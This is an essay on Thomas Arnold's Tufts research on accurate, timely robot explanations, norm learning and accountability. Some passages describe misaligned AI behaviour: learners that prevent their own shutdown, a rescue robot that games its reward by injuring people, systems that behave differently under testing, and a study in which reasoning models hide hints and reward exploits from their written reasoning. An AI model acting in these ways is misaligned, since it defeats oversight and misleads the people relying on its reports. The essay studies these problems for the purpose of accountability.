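# Thomas Arnold on Explanation and Transparency Standards for Robots

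## Arnold, the Tufts laboratory and the case for accountable robots

Thomas Arnold is an ethicist and research associate at Tufts University's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory, where he studies how robots should behave among people and how people can hold them to account. In an interview with AI and Faith, *Thomas Arnold / Theology, AI, and Human-Robot Interaction*, he says he trained in philosophy, classics and religious studies, and was irritated early on by students who turned questions about mind and meaning into questions about neural networks. Talks with Matthias Scheutz, the laboratory's director, persuaded him that dismissing the subject was "kind of a cop out". Tufts University's *A Robot in Care Space* (2023), the notice of a class he gave on robots for elder care, says he helped design and teach the computer science department's course on the ethics of AI and robotics. He was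 then finishing a Harvard dissertation on appeals to experience in the philosophy of religion.

Arnold's work on explanation is collaborative, and its main statement is *Explaining in Time*, a July 2021 article he wrote with Scheutz and Daniel Kasenberg, a computer scientist at Tufts. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue that a robot working among people must explain its actions accurately, with reasons that match what it represented and used in deciding, and soon enough for the listener to use the answer. The argument grew out of earlier papers on the wider question of what it would take for anyone to hold such a machine to account.

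Their everyday example is a robot deployed to patrol a public boardwalk near Los Angeles and advise people not to litter. After a fight broke out nearby, a distressed bystander pressed the robot's buttons to try to reach the police. The buttons did not call them, and the robot continued its patrol.

Suppose a deep neural network had been steering the robot. Such a network is a *black-box system*, meaning that its inner workings do not show a person why it produced a given output. An engineer could still build a simpler model that roughly predicts when the robot stops and when it drives on, and use it to explain the robot's behaviour. This would be *post hoc interpretation*, an account made afterwards that approximates a system's behaviour without drawing on what determined it. The account might fit most of the robot's day but be wrong about the fight. A *norm* is a social or moral rule about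 what a setting requires, allows or forbids. For instance, people expect help in an emergency, and a city might forbid its robot to leave the pavement for the sand. *Accountability* means that some person answers for a system's conduct and that people can question that conduct, check it against such norms and correct it, none of which the bystander could do.

### Why good moral answers are not enough

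In 2000, the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed judging a machine's morals by comparing it with a person, in a test modelled on Alan Turing's imitation game. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, describe two versions of the test. In one, a judge puts moral questions to a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell their replies apart. In the other, the judge reads pairs of descriptions of actions, one performed by a human and one by a machine, and tries to identify the machine.

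In 2016, Arnold and Scheutz argued against the moral Turing test because it relies on imitation. A machine can give the same replies as a decent person through deception, or through reasoning that would fail in the next case, and the judge sees only the replies. The test also makes human likeness the standard, even for a machine that could behave better. They concluded that evaluators should turn to *verification*, by which they mean checking a design whose principles, rules, inferences and plans are open enough to let evaluators predict the system's behavior.

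Later evidence has made the worry more concrete. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. They rated the language model GPT-4's evaluations above the human ones on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. This result is consistent with passing one version of the test, but the participants learned nothing about how GPT-4 had arrived at its evaluations. Thomas and Hussain object that the 2016 argument overlooks the difference between judging an action and performing one. Their objection does little to weaken the argument, since verification targets the reasoning that produces the action.

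Verification needs access to the design, which Arnold and Scheutz expected most AI systems not to offer. They address that case in *The "Big Red Button" Is Too Late*. The button in the title is an emergency stop for systems built on *reinforcement learning*, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest numerical reward. Such a machine may learn that being switched off reduces its reward, and so learn to prevent it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had worked out how to keep some learners from learning to prevent shutdown, and Mark Riedl had proposed moving the machine, without its noticing, into a simulated world where it could do no harm.

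Arnold and Scheutz grant that these methods may work as intended, but object that they may be used too late. Somebody has to notice a wrong before pressing the button, and the proposals give no means of noticing. By the time someone does, the harm may be under way, and nobody knows what else the machine has learned. Their example of harm without any rebellion is Volkswagen, whose engineers made cars that recognised an emissions test and polluted less during it. The remedy was to find and correct the flaw, and a way to stop the car would have been little use.

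They sketch an "ethical core" in place of the button, a layer of software underneath the AI system that the system cannot access. From time to time, the core copies the running system and tests the copy in a simulated scene with a known right answer. If the copy fails, the core shuts down the original. For example, a rescue robot rewarded for the number of wounded people it reports might discover that wounding healthy people raises its score. A simulated scene could reveal this before the robot hurt a real person. The paper presents the scheme as second best to verification and warns that passing a test guarantees nothing. The scheme is also of limited use for accountability because the core treats the system as a black box, so it can detect that the system would misbehave but not why.

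### Learning rewards and learning norms

Around 2016, Stuart Russell and others were promoting *inverse reinforcement learning* as a way to give machines human values without writing the values down. The machine observes how people act, infers a reward function under which their behaviour would be close to optimal, and then pursues that reward itself.

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) start from the idea that people judge one another by their intentions, reasons and norms, and by what they would have done had things been different. Someone who opens a fire hydrant may be putting out a fire or cooling children in a heat wave, and during a drought either might conflict with limits on water use. The action is the same in each case, so they argue that a machine that learns from the action alone may learn what to do without learning why, and that it has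 no stored reason or rule that a person could ask about or change.

The learner also picks up the faults of those it learns from. Arnold and his co-authors give the example of an agent in a small simulated shop, holding a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to it, with a penalty of 100 if the shop catches it stealing. Buying brings a net 30, while stealing brings 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught. An ordinary reward learner will therefore steal whenever that chance is below 30 per cent, and a machine that infers its values from this agent will learn to shoplift.

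Any learner might have that problem, since it comes from bad examples. Their stronger argument concerns good examples of norms that depend on history. In a world with three states, the only move from *s0* or *s2* is to *s1*. At *s1* the agent can choose action *a1*, which leads to *s2*, or action *a2*, which leads to *s0*. One norm requires that after *s0* the agent go to *s1* and then to *s2*. Another requires that after *s2* it go to *s1* and then somewhere other than *s2*. The right choice at *s1* therefore alternates, depending on which state the agent just left.

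A standard reward function, *R(s, a, s′)*, scores each step by the state, the action and the state that follows. For any such function, a known theorem guarantees that some fixed policy, which assigns one action to each state, earns the maximum reward. A fixed policy makes the same choice at *s1* every time, so no reward function of this kind can single out the alternating behaviour, however many good examples the learner sees.

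The paper puts the resulting failure rate at half of all visits to *s1*, which is the lowest rate an agent without memory can achieve. If such an agent picks *a1* with probability *x*, it complies on a long-run share of 2*x*(1 − *x*) of its visits, which never exceeds one half. An agent that always makes the same choice breaks a norm on every visit after the first, and possibly on the first too.

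The authors propose a hybrid in which the machine still learns, but designers state norms in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually, next or until something else happens. The agent then maximises reward only among the courses of action that best satisfy the norms. For example, in a nine-square grid with two goals, the goal in the upper-left corner is easier to reach, but a rule against entering that corner sends the learner to the other one. People do not have to write every norm by hand, since a machine might take norms from spoken instruction or infer them from behaviour.

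*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compares that last possibility, *norm inference*, with inverse reinforcement learning. Its norm inference method, which Kasenberg and Scheutz had devised the year before, searches for a short temporal logic formula that the observed behaviour obeys much better than random behaviour would. The method measures a violation by the fewest time steps that would have to be removed for the rest to comply, giving later steps less weight.

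In the first experiment, a robot looks after an ailing person who occasionally signals that care is welcome or unwelcome. Each signal has a probability of 0.1 at every time step, and the robot must act on the latest one until a new one comes. A planner that already had this norm demonstrated the right behaviour in 30 runs of 30 steps. A standard inverse reinforcement learner inferred a reward from those runs and then acted on it. In each of 500 trials, the learner acted wrongly in 30 to 70 per cent of time steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted.

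Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to missing memory, because the current state does not contain the person's last signal, but their set-up does not quite support that explanation. The state does record whether the robot gave care one step earlier, so a robot could obey the norm with no other memory by carrying on as before until it receives a new signal. A reward attached to pairs of states and actions could teach it to do so. The learner they tested had one reward feature for each of the six states and none for actions, so giving care brought the same reward whatever the person had last signalled. This pushed the learner towards always or never giving care, and so towards being wrong about half the time. The result is evidence against that particular learner more than against rewards in general. The three-state example better supports the general claim.

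In the second experiment, the norm learner watched an agent that was following no norm. In each of 50 trials, the researchers assigned random rewards to the squares of a four-by-four grid and let the agent collect as much as it could. The learner inferred rules from the agent's behaviour and followed them, and in many of the trials it collected nearly as much reward as the agent. The researchers compare this to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims, whether or not it has them.

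This is encouraging for norm inference, but it is not a direct comparison, because the two learners were never tested on the same task. The authors did not run norm inference on the consent problem. They say it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time, because searching through formulas is slow. They also concede that someone must supply the basic propositions, such as "consent given", from which it builds its formulas.

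### The reply from reward learning, and a hybrid of 2025

Kasenberg and colleagues raise the obvious reply, which is to add the missing history to the state. If the state included the last consent signal, an ordinary reward would be enough. They answer that designers would have to know in advance which parts of the past matter, and that for a norm nobody has yet identified, this is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Storing everything would not work either, because the agent would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from one case to another.

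But they accept that a system could learn what to remember and what to value together, perhaps by keeping the relevant history in the hidden states of a recurrent neural network. They grant that this might solve the problem of history, but object that people could not readily interpret the result. The concession matters more now than it did in 2018, because networks that condition on long histories have become ordinary. The remaining objection to reward learning is mostly about accountability, since such a system might behave well and still have no reason that a person could inspect or correct. Some defenders of reward learning do not aim for this kind of accountability. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* proposes to study human moral thinking with the principles of reinforcement learning and to use the findings to build machines that pass the test. Its example is an agent that learns to trade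 profit against fair dealing.

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, try to combine both kinds of norm. Written safety and legal rules determine which actions the agent may take in each state, and if it picks a forbidden one, the system carries out the closest permitted action instead. A second component, trained on records of behaviour, estimates what people would normally do. The system also gives the agent a "reputation" between 0 and 1, which falls at once when an action strays from either set of norms and recovers gradually during good behaviour. It multiplies every positive reward by this number, so an agent with a low reputation earns little until it has behaved well for a while.

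They tested it on a simulated car crossing a busy junction, with a reward for speed.

| Driver | Time steps to cross | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 217–225 | Sometimes over the speed limit, but stop for traffic with priority |
| Written and learned norms (HAVA) | about 225 | Waits at the junction much as the humans do |
| Written norms only | about 150 | Legal, with very abrupt acceleration |
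| Learned norms only | about 160 | Accelerates like a human, then crosses without stopping |

A statistical test could not distinguish HAVA's driving from that of the "human" drivers, but those drivers were also simulated, using the same traffic model that supplied the safety rules. The match appeared only after the researchers made reputation recover slowly, over 45 good steps; two more forgiving settings produced cars that crossed too fast. The result shows that the combination can work in one simulated junction after tuning.

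HAVA adds history to the state in the form of reputation, as the reward side of the older dispute recommends, but reputation records only how well the agent has behaved. Because the written rules depend only on the current state, a designer who wanted the consent norm would still have to store the last signal. Varys and colleagues also check their system against Kasenberg and Scheutz's demand that a robot's norms be sensitive to context, learnable and communicable. The written rules are communicable, but they say the learned ones are not, since a neural network may hold them. A passenger could in principle be told why the car had waited, but not why it had pulled away so gently.

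Arnold and Scheutz have become less sure that explicit norms inside the robot, their answer in 2017, are enough on their own. In *Extended Norms* (2022), they suggest that neither learned preferences nor written norms may suffice in real settings, where the reasoning and the exchange of information may have to be distributed. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), they argue that every approach so far, whether it relies on logic or on data, has ignored the difficulty that norms have a spirit that rigid interpretation misses. For example, a boardwalk robot that kept off the sand while someone lay injured there would follow the letter of its rule but miss its spirit.

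The laboratory has also begun to examine language models. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), who include Scheutz but not Arnold, built test cases in which a model has to use unstated social norms to work out what a speaker is referring to.

### The person standing beside the robot

None of the designs from 2016 to 2018 would have helped the bystander on the boardwalk much. Verification helps an expert who can read the design, and the ethical core helps whoever runs the simulated tests. The 2018 experiments counted errors and rewards, but no one asked either learner a question.

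Arnold and colleagues came closest in their 2017 paper. They imagined a robot standing in a queue and listed the different explanations a person nearby might want: how it learned what standing in line is, that it is there for a ticket, or that this is how a line works. They gave no method for producing these explanations. Explicit norms give a robot something true to report, but somebody still has to work out how it should choose the relevant part and explain it to a stranger who has a few seconds and no access to the code.

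*Explaining in Time* starts with that stranger. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the boardwalk robot could have stated its general role and the tasks it was designed for, perhaps before anyone asked. It could have named the regulations it follows, or explained that only an authorised city official could redirect it. A recorded message could contain the same sentences, but Arnold and colleagues count them as an explanation only if they match how the robot actually decides. They then apply this condition to the causes, purposes and norms that a robot's account may have to cover.

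## What an explanation must report: causes, purposes and norms

### Why the stated reason must be the real one

People usually act on an explanation. A bystander who learns that a patrol robot cannot contact the police will look for a phone, and a nurse who hears that a delivery robot is waiting for the lift will walk round it. Arnold and colleagues begin their case for accuracy with people's need to rely on a system to do its job.

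A post hoc account may fail people just when they rely on it. Suppose an engineer's simplified model of a pavement robot produces the explanation "I stop for people". If the neural network steering the robot actually responds to upright, walking shapes, the explanation will be false when someone is sitting on the pavement or using a wheelchair, and anyone who relied on it then could get hurt. Arnold and colleagues therefore conclude that an explanation must report what the robot represented about its surroundings and what it used to decide.

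They also give a moral reason. The person in the street or the hospital room deserves not to be deceived by a slogan or a rationalisation unconnected to the robot's design. In *Justifiability and AI*, a paper on opaque systems in fields such as criminal justice, health care and finance, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note that critics often say post hoc methods produce such rationalisations.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "may name the wrong thing" to "must report the real thing". An engineer could test the simplified model on people who sit, crawl and roll, and if it kept predicting correctly, pedestrians could rely on it. Arnold and colleagues concede that predicting a robot matters more than explaining it on some joint tasks, though they would not call the prediction an explanation. Their argument is strongest where nobody can list in advance the situations that need testing,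 such as on a public pavement.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, concludes more drastically that machine learning should not be used for decisions that need an explanation. He argues that whether a decision needs one depends on the decision and its potential for harm, regardless of who or what makes it. His daughter should explain why she hit her brother, for example, but need not explain why she broke into a dance. He then describes a catch-22. To check a machine's explanation for refusing a loan, a person must already know which considerations are acceptable, such as the applicant's debts and savings, and which are not, such as height. But someone who knows this could write the acceptable considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

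Arnold and colleagues cite this argument with sympathy, and it supports the explicit norms they had long recommended. But it requires more knowledge than a checker needs. A loan officer can reject "the applicant is short" as a reason without being able to write a complete lending rule. A robot may also need machine learning to recognise a child or a ramp in a camera image, even if explicit rules decide what it does next. "I saw a child" would then accurately report what the robot represented, but its reason for classifying the shape as a child would stay hidden. The accuracy demand is hard to meet when explaining such classifications.

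Robbins differs from Arnold and colleagues in two further ways. He wants to sort decisions beforehand into those that need explaining and those that do not, but waiting at a crossing is a trivial decision until somebody needs the space. He also directs the explanation to the person using the algorithm, because that person must be able to overrule the algorithm. Arnold and colleagues are mainly concerned with the *explainee*, the person who receives the explanation, who may have no control over the robot or training in how it works.

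### Causes

For Arnold and colleagues, a causal account describes both the processes that ran inside the robot and the situation as the robot represented it. An accurate explanation can include a representation that was false. If a robot let go of a cup because it misheard its user, it should report the instruction it registered, even though nobody gave that instruction.

Their example is a robot that drops something. It may have fumbled, tossed the object away, or let go because it mistakenly believed a user had told it to. These can look much the same to an onlooker. A causal explanation distinguishes them by including what would have happened otherwise, for example that the robot would have kept hold if the gripper had not failed. The remedies also differ, since a new gripper will not fix a fault in speech recognition. But the robot can make the distinction only if it has an explicit record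 of what it was trying to do and can compare the result with it.

Arnold and colleagues use a flagpole example from the philosophy of science to show why a reliable correlation may explain nothing. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a pole's shadow is as long as the pole is high, so anyone who measures a ten-metre shadow can infer a ten-metre pole. The philosopher Wesley Salmon pointed out that the shadow still doesn't explain the pole, because the pole helps to create the shadow and not the other way round. Arnold and colleagues compare the robot's architecture to the pole and its behaviour to the shadow.

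The comparison does not fully support their argument, because a post hoc method can involve intervention as well as observation. An engineer can remove a pedestrian from a test scene and see whether the robot still stops. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews several theories of causation, including the interventionist theory, which holds that one thing causes another if intervening on the first changes the second. By that standard, if the robot no longer stops, the engineer has found a cause without opening the robot. The test would not reveal how the robot represented the pedestrian or what it was trying to do, since it might stop for any object of that size. More tests would narrow down the possibilities, but a passer-by cannot run them.

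Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and concluded that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes, and they ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't state the alternative. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it shut, but not to why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either. A robot's explanation would therefore be accurate but of little use if it listed everything the robot had used in deciding.

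Arnold and colleagues accept that no explanation can cover every cause, and they ask that it be accurate about the causes it singles out. The contrast can even make explaining easier for the robot. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle and not a spider, it is enough to mention the six legs and leave out the eyes and wings.

However, a robot that selects which causes to report can still give an accurate answer that doesn't address the question. If someone asks a robot why it took the back corridor instead of the main one, it might reply that it was delivering medicine. That could be true, and the robot could have used it in deciding, but it would have been just as true if the robot had taken the main corridor. So the stated cause should be accurate, but it should also meet Miller's requirement that it account for the difference between what happened and what the listener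 expected.

The two works disagree about persuasion. Miller suggests that when the aim is to win trust, persuading people that a decision was correct might sometimes matter more than giving them its true cause. He adds that a less likely but more convincing explanation might be better if it gets them to act in some positive way. Arnold and colleagues want to rule this out. They warn that without a technical link between what a system reports about itself and how it chose its action, explainability "is consistent with convincing deception".

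### Purposes

Someone who asks "why?" may want to know about a process or a purpose. Robbins imagines his daughter explaining why she hit her brother by saying that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at high velocity. This correctly describes how she did it, but her father wants to hear that the boy had taken her favourite stuffed animal.

A robot's purpose also helps people predict what it will do next. Arnold and colleagues observe that explaining an action still in progress implicitly commits the robot to how it will continue. Someone who has watched a robot go to the left-hand corner for a ball twenty times can predict that it will go left again, but cannot tell whether it is heading for the corner or the ball until somebody moves the ball. If the robot says it plans to find the ball, the listener also learns that it would have searched the opposite corner had the ball been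 there.

Arnold and colleagues want a robot's stated purpose to correspond to something in its internal operation, such as a plan, which is more than the intentional stance requires. They contrast such a robot with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and Atari games by building its own model of each one. MuZero only has to win, so it never has to report its model to anyone, whereas a robot that shares a space with people has to fit its plans around theirs.

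### Norms

Arnold and colleagues describe a robot that is low on power but stays where it is because a child is blocking the charging station and moving might hurt the child. A person who knew only the robot's purpose would see only that it failed to recharge. The explanation must also include the norm against pursuing that purpose in a way that might hurt the child.

A robot's explanation "I stayed still to avoid hurting the child" is accurate only if the robot represented a child and had a rule that put the child's safety before charging. If it would have waited the same way for a cardboard box, the accurate explanation is "something was blocking my charger".

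Their real case comes from Pittsburgh. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when she found a Starship Technologies delivery robot standing in the curb cut, the ramp from the street to the pavement. In an essay excerpted by NCDJ, a centre for disability journalism, she recalls sitting in the street as the traffic light turned green, then climbing the curb beside the ramp. Arnold and colleagues write that the robot was designed to wait there for the crossing signal. They argue that it had no concept of blocking someone, so people could deal with the violation only afterwards, which may be too late to prevent harm.

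The company described the cause differently. According to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), a spokesman apologised and said that the robots should wait behind the ramp, and that a mapping error had caused the problem at that intersection. On this account, the fault was closer to a mistaken belief than a bad plan. The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident on Forbes* reports that the company later withdrew the apology because its video showed Ackerman passing the robot "without stopping". She stood by the word "trapped", saying that it referred to her having to change her path and that the robot should not have been there.

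The dispute matters because each cause calls for a different fix. Starship changed its maps to leave more space at crossings, and CBS News' *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus* reported that testing would restart under human supervision. But another wheelchair user, Heather Tomko, had told The Pitt News that a robot in the middle of the pavement had left her no room to pass on the same day. Better maps of the crossings would not have helped her. A norm of giving way to people who cannot get past would cover both incidents, if the robot could detect that someone was stuck.

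A robot can also mislead people by referring to norms. Arnold and colleagues call it "crass and manipulative" for a robot to say, "I'm sorry if I've hurt you, I'm just trying to help," if no norm of helping guides its choices. The sentence could lead the injured person to excuse the robot, and perhaps to stay close to it, because of a commitment that the robot does not have. Since such a robot has no motive of its own, whoever gave it the line is responsible for the manipulation. Arnold and colleagues accept "I'm sorry" as an idiom, but they want "helping" to refer at least to a shared standard that the robot's architecture can account for, as when a robot declines to give an answer because helping is not allowed during a test.

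Serve, a delivery robot company, has since used much the same language. After one of its robots smashed through a Chicago bus shelter, the company put up an advertisement there in which the robot, Nasir, says it is "really sorry" and promises to do better, according to CBS News' *Delivery robot apologizes for breaking CTA bus shelter*. People can easily tell that the poster is a joke, but if the robot made the same promise beside the broken glass, they could mistake it for a report about how the robot would behave.

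Some ethicists also worry about talk of robots and norms. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that calling a machine "moral" invites people to believe that it may care about them. They would call such machines safe robots instead, and they propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically. They also criticise Scheutz's argument that almost any everyday decision can become morally charged if a robot might cause harm, replying that by this logic phones and kettles would need moral reasoning too.

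Arnold and colleagues answer that a genuine explanation in terms of norms keeps those norms explicit and traceable in the design, so it neither lets designers "off the hook" nor requires "moral" robots. The critique does not quite say that such explanations excuse designers, but it cites other scholars who want responsibility to stay with humans. It also praises Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack while the human operator remains responsible for every decision.

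The answer is good but incomplete. A written rule has an author whom others can find and question, and a robot can report a rule without being a moral agent. But being able to trace a rule to its author does not by itself make anyone accountable for it, so a company could have legible norms and still blame the robot. The two sides agree more about language than the exchange suggests, since both object to words that make a robot seem to care.

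### Explanation or justification

The article is inconsistent about whether a robot must justify itself. In the abstract, Arnold and colleagues call for explanations that are accurate along "causal, purposive, and justificatory lines". On norms, they write that explanations are not justifications and that justification "is not the exact demand being made here". Later, they say their own system's explanations can form a justification.

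An explanation gives the reasons something happened, while a justification defends it as right or acceptable. Robbins illustrates the difference with a chess player who makes a move because it will leave the board looking balanced. The move happens to be the best one available, but the player's explanation, though true, does not justify it. The player never considered the reasons that do.

A robot built to justify itself could exploit this difference by searching for the best defence of whatever it had done. Arnold and colleagues back away from talk of justification because they fear this kind of rationalisation.

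Their statements fit together if the robot's task is to report which norms it used and how it ranked them, and people then judge whether those norms excuse the action. Most people would accept a report that the low-battery robot put a child's safety before charging, so the explanation would also serve as a justification. If the robot had put charging first, an accurate report would give people reason to condemn it or its designers. On this reading the abstract's claim is still too strong, because a robot can give a fully accurate explanation of an action it cannot justify.

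### People and language models also misreport their reasons

Holding robots to this standard may seem unfair when people do not meet it. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that trust in AI-based science does not require full transparency, and points out that human thinking is opaque too. Irrelevant features can sway scientists when they classify something, without their noticing, yet others can still have good grounds for trusting those scientists.

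That argument concerns trust. It allows people to rely on a robot that has a good record and explains nothing, but it does not make a false explanation acceptable. Engineers have some choice about how a robot produces its reports, whereas nobody can redesign a colleague so that her reports match her motives.

That choice now matters in practice, because a manufacturer could use a language model to produce a fluent reason for anything a robot does. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the reasons models give match what drove their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers inferred that the hint had caused the change and checked whether the model's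 written reasoning acknowledged it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

In another experiment, they trained a model in six settings where it could earn reward by exploiting a planted flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

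These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and planted hints differ from everyday reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would misreport a robot's reasons. They do show that a plausible, relevant explanation can omit the factor that decided the outcome, which is the failure Arnold and colleagues warn about. The same method would work on robots. Researchers would change one known influence on a decision and check whether the explanation mentions it. A robot that draws its explanations from the same rules that choose its actions should pass this test for anything those rules control, but it could still fail to report how input from its cameras and microphones affected the decision.

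## Why an explanation must come in time and allow questions

Even an accurate report of a robot's reasons is no use to the person asking if it comes too late to act on. Arnold and colleagues therefore also require explanations to come "in time", a phrase that covers several separate claims in their article.

### What "in time" covers

The most obvious claim is that an explanation has a deadline. Someone on a street or in a hospital room cannot wait for an audit of the robot's architecture or listen to the full history of its decision. Arnold and colleagues don't specify a number of seconds, which is reasonable because the deadline depends on the situation. A person in the path of a moving trolley has perhaps two seconds, while a ward manager reviewing yesterday's deliveries has all afternoon.

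Composing an explanation also takes time and processing power, and speaking may delay the robot's task. People who pass in a corridor don't explain every sidestep, and Arnold and colleagues see no need for a robot to do so either. They think it should take the time to explain when a simple explanation could change what people do next.

Other claims concern the content of the explanation, which may have to cite the robot's history as well as its present situation. If a nurse told the robot ten minutes ago to stay out of a room, nothing visible at the door will explain why it is waiting there. Norms and purposes can also involve time. A robot may move faster than usual because it follows a norm against wasting people's time, and a sensible errand can become inconsiderate if the robot ignores how long it will keep others waiting.

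The explanation must also match how the robot made the decision at the time, even if the robot has since learned that the decision was mistaken.

These demands can conflict, since a robot with a fuller record of its past has more to search before it answers. Arnold and colleagues would give up detail rather than accuracy, accepting an imprecise first answer if it is true and the listener can ask for more.

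### Five seconds in the park

The patrol robot incident shows how little time there may be for an explanation. According to NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019), it happened in Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, where the robot kept to a cement path. Arnold and colleagues cite this report but place the incident on a boardwalk in Santa Clarita. When a fight broke out in the car park, Cogo Guebara ran to the robot, which had "POLICE" written on its body, and pressed its emergency button. It told her to "step out of the way". She thought it might want to see her face, so she crouched in front of the camera.

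Her companion dialled 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, a woman with a bleeding head left on a stretcher. The button had been calling Knightscope, which makes and leases the robots, because the police had not yet connected it to their department.

At 150 words a minute, a comfortable listening pace, the robot could have said about twelve words in five seconds. "This button calls Knightscope, not the police. Call 911" is eleven words, counting each digit. This message gives the cause of the silence and corrects the belief that kept Guebara pressing the button. It doesn't state a purpose or cite a norm, and its second sentence gives advice rather than an explanation.

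Arnold and colleagues suggest answers about the robot's role, its rules and who could redirect it. These might all be accurate, but they would have helped her less because none would have told her how to reach the police.

A recording could have delivered the eleven words, and a label on the button could have delivered them before the fight started. The park had no signs explaining the robot, and a good sign might have been enough for this incident. A robot that checks its own settings becomes more useful when the facts change. The police chief, Cosme Lozano, planned to route the calls to the department's dispatch centre. The label and the recording would then be wrong until somebody replaced them, while a robot that checked where its button sent calls would give the new answer immediately.

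### Fitting the answer to the listener

Guebara was mistaken about what the robot could do. Another person might want to know what it had perceived, why its designers gave it a certain action, or how that action fits into a plan that others must work around. Arnold and colleagues argue that the robot needs some idea of what the person already understands, so that it can choose which of these things to explain.

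Choosing how much to explain is easier in a hospital corridor, where a longer explanation would mostly delay people. A delivery robot can say "This is for the fourth floor", which takes two to three seconds and lets people decide whether to hold the lift. If staff change its route, it can say "The third floor needs it first". If it must sound an alarm that would normally be too loud for a ward, it can say "This is an emergency" to explain why it is breaking the norm.

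When a robot cannot tell what someone knows, Arnold and colleagues want it to begin with a brief explanation and take follow-up questions, so that the listener helps choose what it explains. They admit that their own system keeps no model of the listener and that the person must always start the conversation. Such a system would have failed Guebara, who had no time for a series of questions and, because she believed that the button called the police, had little reason to ask what it did.

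Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, propose a way for a robot to offer explanations without being asked. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect next. If its next action is not on the list, it explains itself before acting, then adds the action to the list so that the same sequence does not trigger another explanation. It can keep separate lists for different users.

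The researchers based the method on a survey of 33 people, who read about a kitchen robot doing something odd, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If the ratings were entered as 1 to 5, the model implies that about 42 per cent of people who were not at all surprised wanted an explanation, compared with 89 per cent at the middle of the scale. Surprise is therefore a good sign that someone wants an explanation, but not the only one. The survey also did not account for the time an explanation takes, since nobody had to wait for one.

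Participants then rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action, such as the robot being unable to open the dishwasher with its hands full, averaged 4.38. Long lists of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88, and a bare statement of its overall goal averaged only 1.59. These ratings support having a robot that has changed course say "The third floor needs it first". They are not evidence against "This is for the fourth floor", because people in the corridor have seen nothing odd and may only want to know where the robot is going.

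The method would not have helped Guebara either. The patrol robot surprised her by carrying on as usual, and a list of expected actions would have included its next move. To notice the problem, the robot would have needed to understand what people expect when they press an emergency button.

### Experiments on timing

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested whether a robot should explain a failure before or after it happens. They filmed a one-armed mobile robot trying to fetch a screw for a gearbox kit while facing one of three problems. In an online study, 186 people each watched three videos. One version of the robot said only that it could not complete its task. A reactive version waited until an action failed and then named it. A proactive version kept checking its assumptions, such as that the bin held screws, and spoke when it found that one was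 false.

| Version | Correct cause: bin empty | Correct cause: bin moved | Correct cause: tray out of reach | "Appropriate time" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 24% | 59% | 33% | 3.76 |
| Reactive | 38% | 57% | 39% | 4.35 |
| Proactive | 63% | 73% | 81% | 5.52 |

The proactive robot did best throughout, and 127 of the 186 viewers preferred it. But it also gave better reasons, since it could say that the tray was too far away, while the reactive robot could only say which step had failed. The content of the explanations apparently affected the timing ratings too. The first two versions spoke at the same point, but viewers judged the timing of the reactive robot, which had told them more, to be more appropriate. The study is good evidence for giving the real reason early, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the timing.

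Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, varied timing more directly. They put 32 people in a driving simulator with an automated car that explained its actions beforehand, explained them afterwards, gave no explanation, or explained and then let the driver approve or reject the action. Drivers trusted the car more and preferred it more strongly when it explained before acting, but their anxiety and mental workload were no different.

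*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving study by Haspiel and others that compared explanations given seven seconds before an action, one second before and seven seconds after. Cruz and colleagues say that earlier explanations led to better understanding. This needs some caution, because Du and colleagues, who include Haspiel, wrote that no study had yet explored timing systematically.

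The explanations people like may also differ from the ones that help them. Du and colleagues recount a 2015 simulator study in which drivers felt most positive when the car explained only why it was acting, but drove most safely when it explained both why and how.

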